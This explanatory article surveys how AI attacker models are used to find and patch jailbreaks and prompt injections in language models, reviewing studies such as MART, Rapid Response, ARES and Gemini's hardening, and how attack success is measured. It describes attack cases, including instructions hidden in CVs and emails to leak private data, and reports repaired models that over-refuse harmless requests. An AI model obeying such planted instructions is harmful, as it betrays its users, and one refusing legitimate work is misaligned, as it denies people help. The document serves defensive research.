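# Using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities in other AI systems while preserving beneficial uses

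## How AI flaws are found, patched and measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them to be helpful and to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, but the models sometimes comply anyway. At first people looked for these failures by hand, writing prompts until a model misbehaved. Developers now give much of that work to other AI models, which write the attacks, often grade the results, and in some set-ups also produce the examples used to fix the model. The aim is to find each failure before someone with bad intentions does, and to fix it without making the model less useful to everyone else.

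### What counts as a flaw

A software vulnerability is usually an identifiable mistake in the code, such as a missing check on the length of an input, which a programmer can fix by adding the check. A language model has no such line of code to fix. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted little by little, and the same weights are used in everything the model does. To repair the model itself, a developer has to train it further, which makes the bad answer less likely but not impossible. The extra training may also change other behaviour. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about making poison may start refusing a parent who asks what to do about the rat poison under the sink.

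Most of the effort goes into two kinds of failure, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is worse because it unblocks a whole class of harmful requests rather than a single behaviour. A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override instructions with higher authority, and it is often hidden in a web page, email or file that the model reads. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. For example, a job candidate might hide an instruction in a CV that tells a recruiter's AI system to approve the application.

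The CV example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, the attacker types a database command into an ordinary field, such as the one for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV through the same channel, as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix of that kind, and that developers should work on making it rarer and less damaging.

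Companies disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on paying outsiders for reported bugs, found that nearly all vendors accept reports of flaws such as one customer gaining access to another's data, but they treat harmful output much less consistently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering any conditions or behaviours that let a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition clearly includes jailbreaks. Because it depends on policy, the same answer can be a flaw at one company and part of the normal service at another.

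### The loop from search to release

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures before others do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations in the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats. When one AI model attacks another, the first is called the attacker model and the second the defender model.

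A full round starts with searching for failures and checking that they are real. The system is then repaired, tested on attacks kept out of training, tested on harmless requests, released, and monitored.

The search for flaws is the easy part to automate. An attacker model writes thousands of attacks, and a defender model answers them. Another AI model usually grades the answers, but it will flag some harmless ones and miss some harmful ones, so somebody has to check the flagged answers before a developer trains on them.

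A patch is any change that closes a discovered failure. The developer can train the defender model further, or add or retrain a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The developer can also change the surrounding system, which may be the best option for prompt injection. David C passes on the rule that a model reading text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not be able to do anything a stranger could not do. In the same post, David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

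After a repair, a model may have memorised the attacks it was trained on without learning anything more general. Only a held-out test, which uses attacks that played no part in the repair, can reveal this. A harder test uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests, so it must also be tested on harmless requests to check for over-refusal, which is when the model or a classifier declines legitimate requests. Some over-refusal is deliberate, since a developer may block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

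None of this testing can prove that a system is secure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that randomness in machine learning makes it harder to apply the formal verification methods engineers use elsewhere. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring a system after release. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so David C suggests logging the system's failed actions, because a series of them may mean someone is refining an attack. Whatever developers find goes back to the start of the loop.

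### Where the method came from

The repair half is older than chatbots. In the 2010s researchers found that image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, failed on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence down as a single problem with an attacker inside it:

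$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ a measure of how wrong the network is. The inner part is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$, from the set $S$ of permitted small changes, that makes the network most wrong. The outer part is the repair, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case error, averaged over all the pictures, as small as possible. This method is called adversarial training. In practice, the program alternates between the two parts, making the most damaging change it can find to each picture and then training the network on the altered picture.

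Adversarial training made networks more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, a network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 87.3% for a network with adversarial training. Under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried on the adversarially trained network, its accuracy was 45.8%, so it still misclassified more than half of the altered pictures. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained against a quick one-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to a stronger one. Very small networks trained against a strong attack failed to learn and put every picture in the same category.

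Five years later, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the search for flaws in chatbots. One model wrote questions, a chatbot from DeepMind answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Prompted only with the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, the first model produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. For comparison, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes a large effort with human attackers, came with a dataset of 38,961 attacks, including those that failed.

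When Perez and colleagues searched more aggressively, using reinforcement learning to reward the attacker model for each offensive reply it drew, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. A developer who relied on that evidence alone would have patched only one weakness. The automatic search did find failures that people had missed, and people found some that it missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 were absent from a comparable human-written dataset. The researchers mostly proposed repairs rather than carrying them out. For example, a developer could delete an offensive joke that appeared 546 times in the training data.

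In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) combined finding flaws with patching them, arguing that automatic red teaming typically found risks without addressing them. At Meta, they started an attacker and a defender from the same 65-billion-parameter model, with about 2,400 hand-written prompts to draw on. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, the defender answered, and two scoring models rated every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe answers and the defender on the answers that scored well on both counts. The helpfulness score kept out bare refusals, such as one that scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness.

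According to the automatic scorer, the share of unsafe answers on prompts kept out of training fell by 85% after four rounds, from 31.4% to 4.8%. Human raters found a smaller drop of about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The automatic scorer had also selected the training data, so the defender had four rounds in which to learn what that scorer rated as safe. Ge and colleagues used the human ratings to check for this problem.

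Helpfulness on the project's own test set was 3–4% lower after the fourth round than after the first, and it barely changed on a public one. The attacker's success rate against the defender was 30% in the first round, rose to 32% in the second, and then fell to 20% and 10%. The researchers trained both models together because each update to the defender may open new failures, and the early rise fits that reasoning. They stopped at 10% because the attacker was no longer finding enough failures to train on, and they expected further progress to need human attackers or other methods. The defender may still have many flaws that this attacker could not find.

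Later work keeps the same overall design but changes its components. *MTSA* (2025) uses MART as a baseline and extends the repeated rounds to multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's GPT-Red takes a similar approach.

### Measuring attacks

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack works. Those can be wildly different numbers. If a single attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

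$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, the same attack has about a 60% chance of working at least once. They also tested Llama 2-7B, an old open model, on 50 harmful requests. When each request was tried once, none of the replies counted as harmful. When each was tried 100 times, half of the requests drew at least one reply that their stricter AI judge counted as harmful, though some of the output was incoherent. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a patch has worked. Nguyen and colleagues take these results as a sign that safety training may suppress a behaviour without removing it.

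Published comparisons of jailbreak methods can be misleading when the methods get different numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a well-known result in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 attempts at each request, while the other had one. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

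The judge matters at least as much. Among the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, one type succeeded 96.0% of the time under a judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time under a judge that checked whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. Even a decent judge can mislead if it makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on half of all requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors tend towards false alarms on one system and misses on the other, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, and one system looks safer even though both are equally vulnerable. Test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that in one popular set, complying with only 1 of the 10 "harmful" requests about political activities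 would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

An attack success rate means little unless readers know how many tries each request got and who judged the replies. Comparing a system before and after a patch is safer than comparing across studies, provided that the attacks, the number of tries and the judge stay the same. Even then, the judge can make mistakes if the patch changes the style of the replies.

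Evaluations of a classifier should report two rates, which *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines as the missed-attack rate (the share of malicious requests let through) and the benign pass rate (the share of harmless requests let through). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, so a classifier that passes 99.9% of them has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Neither rate depends on how many harmful requests actually arrive, so a patch can seem to do less damage to legitimate use than it does.

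### An invented example

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. After a patch, it catches 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 99 |
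| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | about 9% | about 2% |

The patch blocks four more harmful requests, but it also blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones, or about a thousand for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the four requests would have led to. Many people would accept it to block help with a pandemic virus, but nobody should accept it to block mildly rude poems. It also depends on who sent the 4,000 harmless requests. Classifiers tend to err on requests that resemble harmful ones, so the burden probably falls on people such as toxicologists and security engineers, whose work involves asking about dangerous subjects.

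In a laboratory test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same patch would look like an obvious success, because the classifier would catch 40 more attacks and wrongly block only 4 more harmless requests. Only the mix of requests has changed, not the classifier. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) points out that most real use is harmless, so a filter with excessive false positives is especially frustrating for users.

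The catch rate also overstates how much the patch protects, because it measures only single attempts. After the patch, a harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through. If an attacker could make 90 independent attempts, the formula above gives a 60% chance that at least one would succeed, down from 99% before the patch. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer who monitors usage can suspend the account long before the ninetieth. Monitoring is therefore part of the defence, and it may also let the developer use a less aggressive filter.

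### Three questions for any patch

Whether a round of finding and patching flaws does any good depends on whether the discovery leads to a lasting repair, how much the repair hinders legitimate users, and who else could use the discovery. Developers tend to publish more about some of these than others.

A patch lasts if it holds against attacks devised after it was made and still works after the model's next update. A success rate measured on the day of the patch is weak evidence of either.

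Even a careful count of false positives can understate the harm to users. Some services send blocked requests to a less capable model, called a fallback. The user still gets an answer, so they may never complain, even if the answer is worse. Users who expect a refusal may also stop asking, which leaves no request to count.

A discovered flaw is dual use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. The prompts that train a defender would be just as useful to an attacker, and so would the model that wrote them. Perez and colleagues recognised this in 2022. They noted that an outside attacker needs only one success while the owner has to guard against everything, and that an attack on one model often works on others. They also noted that the owner has full access to the model and its training data, is free from the usage limits that slow outsiders down and, most importantly, can find and fix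 failures before release. Fixing them early protects only the owner's own system, however. Longpre and colleagues describe universal flaws, which can affect many AI systems, and found that organisations receiving a report do not by default pass it on. One company can fix such a flaw while its competitors' models remain vulnerable, and the safety of those models then depends partly on how well the first company keeps the flaw secret.

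## Rapid response and automated repair in published research

Several research teams have published complete repair loops in enough detail to show the downsides of each repair. Some retrained only the filter in front of the model, while others retrained the model itself, sometimes training an attacker model alongside it.

### Patching from a single example

By late 2024, defences against jailbreaks had a poor record, and attackers had publicly broken even some of the strongest within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed the more modest aim of accepting that some jailbreaks will get through, watching for them, and blocking each one quickly.

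The procedure starts when monitoring detects a successful jailbreak. A language model generates roughly a thousand variants, covering many harmful requests. The developer mixes these with an equal number of harmless prompts and retrains a filter on the mixture. The filter checks each prompt before it reaches the main model. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, tried this on six types of jailbreak. Their filter was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, and it protected OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models.

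With one observed example of each attack type, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that drew a harmful answer, according to an AI judge) by 99.6% on new attempts of the same types and by 93.6% on altered versions kept out of training. The team also had a model write text-matching patterns, which block any prompt containing certain strings. These worked well on the familiar attacks but much less well on the altered ones, as expected from the National Cyber Security Centre's warning about filters that look for known phrases.

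Most of the benefit came from the number of variants. When the filter was trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, about 12% of attacks, familiar and altered combined, still succeeded. With a thousand variants per attack type, about 1.3% did. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less and not consistently.

Peng and colleagues took care that the filter did not improve just by blocking more prompts. The filter gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold. After retraining, the researchers reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. They then measured refusals on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found only a slight increase.

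This result probably understates how often the filter blocks harmless requests. The filter's harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have partly adapted to that collection. WildChat's compilers had removed inappropriate content, so the test contained few of the requests that a filter is most likely to block by mistake.

Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it but not before, so the first few attackers succeed. That may be tolerable when misuse takes a long series of exchanges, but the researchers say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer could do serious damage. They also warn that attackers who understand the procedure might design attacks around it. Their benchmark cannot test this because they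 chose the altered attacks in advance.

### Keeping the filter up to date

Later work has mostly tried to turn this one-off patch into routine maintenance. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and Chow (2025) retrained a jailbreak detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. The share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This works because universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's attacks. A detector that learns from its own decisions could still keep missing entirely new attacks, so they added a second check that tests whether a prompt makes a model comply with requests already known to be harmful, whatever the prompt looks like.

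Updating a filter to block new attacks can also make it perform worse on its original data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags prompts unlike its training data and then learns from them. It needed a median of two updates to block every attempt of a new type. Afterwards it scored 85% on its original data, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, while Llama Guard scored 80% after similar updates.

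*LiSA* (2026) builds a memory of rules from users' reports of wrong decisions, without changing the filter itself. Such reports are sparse and sometimes mistaken, so the system applies a broad rule only when enough reports support it. When the filter blocks a harmless request, the user can therefore have some influence over the repair by reporting the error.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes what is probably the closest successor to Rapid Response in a live service, a 1.7-billion-parameter filter that its developers updated in six rounds. The system monitors real traffic for new jailbreaks and for kinds of harm it does not yet cover. For each failure, a model writes matched harmful and harmless prompts, and training concentrates on those the current filter gets wrong. The harmless prompts matter because a filter trained only on new attacks may learn to block everything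 that resembles them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also learn from generated examples, are a much larger effort of the same general kind.

### A budget for false positives

Every retraining is a chance to catch more attacks by blocking more harmless requests. The abstract of SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 security conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, gives a rule for deciding whether a retrained filter may replace the old one. If $R$ is recall, the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, $F$ is the false-positive rate and $B$ is the budget, the rule amounts to

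$$R_{\text{new}} \ge R_{\text{old}} \quad \text{and} \quad F_{\text{new}} \le B$$

A filter that fails either condition does not ship. Agents keep attacking the live filter, and the next round of training uses both the attacks that get through and the legitimate prompts the filter wrongly blocks. The abstract gives no results and no figure for the budget, so it is evidence that practitioners use such a rule but not that the rule works well.

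This rule seems sensible because $B$ is fixed, so a long run of updates cannot keep making the filter slightly more annoying. Peng and colleagues applied a strict version by holding the refusal rate at its old level.

The difficulty is measuring $F$. If a filter blocks none of $n$ harmless test prompts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that a filter meets a budget of 0.1%, a developer therefore needs to test about 3,000 harmless prompts if the filter blocks none of them, and more if it blocks any. The prompts also have to include borderline requests like those professionals send, because a filter can easily stay within budget on clearly harmless requests, such as those about recipes or holiday plans.

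A filter can exceed its false-positive budget even when nobody retrains it. Some filters, called probes, read the main model's internal activity instead of the text. If the developer updates the main model, the probe's scores shift while its threshold stays the same, so the false-positive rate changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measured this change in 63 cases. In about 90% of them, the average and spread of the scores on harmless prompts after the update were enough to account for the change to within a factor of 1.5. Developers can therefore recheck the false-positive rate after each model update using only harmless prompts.

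### When the reward model is wrong too

A better filter leaves the flaw in the model. To remove it, developers usually return to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that originally trained the model to refuse. A second AI system, the reward model, learns from people's preferences to score answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project, starts from the problem that the reward model has its own blind spots.

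In the form of reinforcement learning they used, the model writes several answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward $r$ minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r(y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(y_j)$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a developer finds a real jailbreak, the model answers it with one refusal and one harmful reply, and the reward model scores them 2 and 6. The advantages are −2 and +2, so training on the jailbreak makes the harmful reply more likely and the jailbreak more effective.

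ARES therefore tests both the language model and the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter attacker model writes new attacks, along with a harmful answer and a safe answer to each. An AI judge rates the language model's reply, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. The search favours approaches that have already worked, but a cap on this preference prevents it from relying too heavily on one, a problem DeepMind's attacker model had in 2022.

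Liang and colleagues repair the system in two stages. They first retrain the reward model on the cases it scored wrongly, so that it scores the safe answer higher. They then retrain the language model on the prompts that drew harmful answers, using the repaired reward model to score its new answers. Both stages also include ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

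They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The table compares the model before the safety repair with two repaired versions, one using a standard public safety dataset of about 10,800 examples and the other using 4,000 samples from ARES. HarmBench and StrongReject are public sets of harmful requests. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

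| | Before repair | Public safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80% | 77% | 82% |

The version trained on public safety data scored 77% on mathematics, five points below the ARES version. The apparent gain in general knowledge is mostly a recovery, because the model had scored 57% before an earlier round of helpfulness training lowered its score to 48%.

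The team also tried training only the language model, which shows roughly how much repairing the reward model adds. After training on 3,000 prompts with the reward model unrepaired, the language model gave safe answers to 86% of HarmBench. The full repair reached 91% with 2,000 samples and 95% with 4,000. This suggests that a faulty reward model weakens a repair considerably, though it did not undo this one.

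Without the data on mistaken refusals, safe answers on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but refusals of harmless requests on XSTest nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%, so comparing the models on safety alone would have favored the worse one.

Liang and colleagues then ran the search again on the repaired model. The share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The second search used the same method, so it could have missed whatever the first one missed. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous cases, and the researchers argue that removing them all would make the model refuse too much. That seems plausible, though they did not test it. One full pass took about 13 hours on eight A100 processors, and the search took nine of those hours.

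### Training attacker and defender together

In ARES, the attacker finishes its work before the repair begins. Other researchers let the attacker and defender adapt to each other during training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI doing this at company scale. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both roles. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

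The paper includes a proof that the defender's answers are safe if the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Suppose a judge scores each answer between −1 and 1, with harmful answers below 0 and a bare refusal at exactly 0. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so its average at equilibrium must be at least 0. If it scored below 0 on some prompt, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium, so no such prompt exists. The proof is limited because "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe, and real training may never reach the equilibrium, as the researchers acknowledge.

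In practice, the gains were substantial but incomplete. Liu and colleagues trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the largest model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, fell from 74% to 37%. Training the same model against a fixed set of attacks reduced the rate only to 51%. An adaptive attack spread over several turns still worked 66% of the time, down from 76%.

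Training preserved conversation quality only because the researchers included ordinary conversations in the data. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's, the 14-billion-parameter model won 37% of the time before training and 38% after. When trained without those conversations, it won 21% of the time but resisted more attacks.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, since a model that can write attacks on request is already unsafe. At Meta, they trained separate attackers and defenders of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their attacker has to get a real answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. If it won whenever the defender lost, it could win by provoking gibberish, which teaches the defender nothing useful. Their judge picks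 the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because AI judges tend to be better at comparing than at scoring.

For their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 70% to 9%, while the model still answered 94% of harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks, down from 100%. On test requests, the success rates of two adaptive attacks that produce readable text fell from 45% and 49% to 7% and 10%. The rate for a third, which produces unreadable strings, fell only from 62% to 25%. The researchers had left that kind of attack out of training.

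Training the attacker contributed less than one might expect. With an attacker that never improved, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak still fell to 17%. With a judge that scored answers one at a time, the rate was 31%. The choice of judge may matter more than whether the attacker keeps improving, at least for this model.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and an 8-billion-parameter defender in alternation, starting the attacker without any examples of known jailbreaks. They then tested the defender on five families of attack it had not trained on, and scored how specific and convincing its harmful answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score fell by 43% after one round and by 76% after three.

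All three experiments included Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which makes the costs easier to compare. The figures for CHASE come from its first round.

| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Markasserithodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on HarmBench, or average harm score for CHASE | 26% → 14% | 25% → 7% | 0.48 → 0.27 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 92% → 95% | 84% → 88% | 44% after |
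| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98% → 94% | 99% → 70% | not tested |
| Conversation quality | 25% → 21% (AlpacaEval 2) | 30% → 33% (AlpacaEval 2) | 7.4 → 5.5 (MT-Bench) |

The untouched model scored 92% on XSTest in one study and 84% in another, so only the changes within a column mean much. The second column shows that a single test of harmless requests can easily mislead. The model trained by Paulus and colleagues became slightly more willing to answer harmless requests containing alarming words, but it refused 30% of harmless requests built like jailbreaks. The researchers suspect their Llama attacker was too weak to produce enough difficult harmless requests for the defender to learn from, and they suggest adding such requests to the training data.

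CHASE has the same problem, but worse. The defender refused none of 100 plain harmless prompts, which the abstract reports as no false refusals. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 3%. On XSTest, the defender refused more than half of the safe requests and answered only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a targeted tradeoff, because many real jailbreaks resemble such requests. But a novelist would find the model close to useless, and its scores fell most in reasoning-heavy subjects such as mathematics and science, which have nothing to do with fiction.

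### How far to trust the results

Nearly all of these numbers come from AI judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that these judges can perform close to chance when the attacks, the model or the subject differ from those used to validate them. Repairs cause this kind of change. For example, the defender trained by Paulus and colleagues learns to offer safe, related information instead of refusing, and a judge validated on plain refusals may misclassify those responses.

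The researchers checked their judges on a small scale. For ARES, three security researchers labelled 100 answers and agreed with the judge on every answer it had rated safe and 96% of those it had rated unsafe. For CHASE, the three people who checked the paper's judge had also written it, and they agreed with one another only moderately well. Liu and colleagues retrained one model with a different judge and still found improvements on most tests, which is better evidence that the model had not simply learned to get high scores from its judge.

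Paulus and colleagues independently retested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Liu and colleagues had released, using a different judge. They found similar proportional gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but no change on a third collection of jailbreaks, where Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39% to 22%. They also trained their own copy of the Llama version from the published code. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 30% to 13%, a much larger loss than Liu and colleagues had reported. Paulus and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and their training run may have differed in ways that matter, but the original helpfulness result looks fragile.

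Another reason for caution is that the training and test attacks were similar. Both teams trained on plain requests from WildJailbreak and then used jailbreak prompts from the same collection as a main test. CHASE directly measured how much this can matter. It trained a defender on one published family of attacks, and the harm score on that family fell by 72% to 87%, depending on the test set. On three of the other families, the score fell by 26% at most, and in one case it rose slightly. Testing only on the first family would have made the defence look excellent.

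The repaired models were also small, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, except for GPT-4o in Rapid Response, where only the filter changed. Liu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models improved more on harmful requests, by an average of 33% at 3 billion parameters and 45% at 14 billion. The loss on harmless requests showed no clear trend. Neither pattern can safely be extended to commercial models many times larger.

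The teams differed in how much of their attack material they released. Peng and colleagues published their whole benchmark, including the attacks, most of which rely on methods that were already public. Paulus and colleagues released their training code but advised keeping attacker models and their prompts in controlled settings. This advice is reasonable, since their attacker succeeded on 56% of test requests against the original Qwen model when given ten tries at each. Markasserithodi and colleagues released the defender but withheld the attacker and its training data. That limits direct reuse, but anyone with enough computing power can train a similar attacker using code that other teams have published.

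## Google DeepMind's continuous automated testing of Gemini

Most of the models in those experiments were small, and most of the attacks were jailbreaks. Google DeepMind has run a similar loop to protect Gemini, the family of large models behind Google's assistant, from prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes automated attackers that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In an indirect prompt injection, the malicious instruction arrives in something the model reads while working for the user, such as an email.

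### The test

An assistant that handles email needs access to private information and permission to send messages, and anyone who knows the user's address can send it text to read. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test of whether an attacker can exploit this. In an invented conversation, the user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and later asks for a summary of the latest email. An outsider wrote that email and hid an instruction in it. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the outsider, and fails if it just summarises the email.

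The outsider controls only the text of the email and doesn't know what the user said earlier. The same email therefore has to work in many different conversations, which is harder than getting a model to misbehave once. The attack success rate here is the share of test conversations in which the private information leaks.

The automated attackers write an email, see how Gemini responds, revise the email and try again. Google wants these attackers to be as strong as possible, because a weak attack can fail even against a vulnerable system. Even with strong attackers, the result is only a lower limit on what a cleverer or more patient attacker could achieve. Using several kinds of attacker helps, because a single attacker can get stuck on one weakness, as DeepMind's did in 2022.

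When a new version of Gemini arrives, the attackers can use the same method to search for new emails that work on that version. This makes it possible to compare versions without crediting the newer one for resisting attacks designed for its predecessor.

The test covers only one kind of harm, the theft of private information. A planted instruction might instead try to delete a file, accept a meeting or insert a false statement into a summary. A low attack success rate on this test would suggest that Gemini resists theft, but it would be weaker evidence that Gemini resists these other attacks.

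### Turning attacks into training data

Google DeepMind used the attackers' successful injections to train Gemini, a process it calls model hardening. The attackers generated these injections in a large number of realistic scenarios. The researchers paired each injection with the response Gemini should have given, then trained Gemini further on the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-Red works on the same principle, with an attacker trained for this purpose.

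Injections and jailbreaks call for different responses. A model should refuse when a user tries to get its help with a weapon. But if a stranger has planted an instruction in an email the user wants summarized, the user has done nothing wrong, so the model should ignore the instruction and write the summary. A model that refused to process any suspicious email would be safe from this attack, but anyone could then disable the assistant by sending its user one. Training on the completed task avoids rewarding such refusals.

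The attack success rate was about 47 percentage points lower for Gemini 2.5, the hardened version, than for Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of approximately 47%, which slightly understates it. For example, a fall from 80% to 33% is 47 percentage points, but it removes 59% of the successful attacks. A rate can only fall by 47 points if it starts at 47% or higher, so the automated attackers must have extracted the private information from Gemini 2.0 in roughly half of the conversations or more.

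It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the hardening, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with and without the attack data, keeping everything else the same, as Liang and colleagues did when they removed one component of ARES at a time. Comparing Gemini 2.0 with 2.5 is still what matters to someone choosing between them.

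According to Google DeepMind (2025), the hardening had no significant effect on Gemini's performance on normal tasks. This is encouraging, particularly since the repaired model in CHASE got worse at mathematics and science. However, I would expect damage to show less on normal tasks than on requests where the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document or email.

 

Someone might ask the assistant to complete the to-do list in a colleague's email, or to fill in a form following the notes at the top. These instructions come from a third party, as an injection does, and only the user's request makes them legitimate. A model that learned to treat every instruction in an email as suspect would handle such requests badly but still do well on standard tests of mathematics or coding. The equivalent of XSTest for prompt injection would be a set of harmless emails whose instructions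 the user wants followed.

### Why old attacks flatter a defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to rerun attacks that worked in the past. Good results on a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can adapt to the defence.

Some notation shows why. Let $s(a, D)$ be the share of conversations in which attack $a$ works against a defended system $D$, and let $A$ be the fixed list. Then

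$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s(a, D)\ \le\ \max_{a}\ s(a, D)$$

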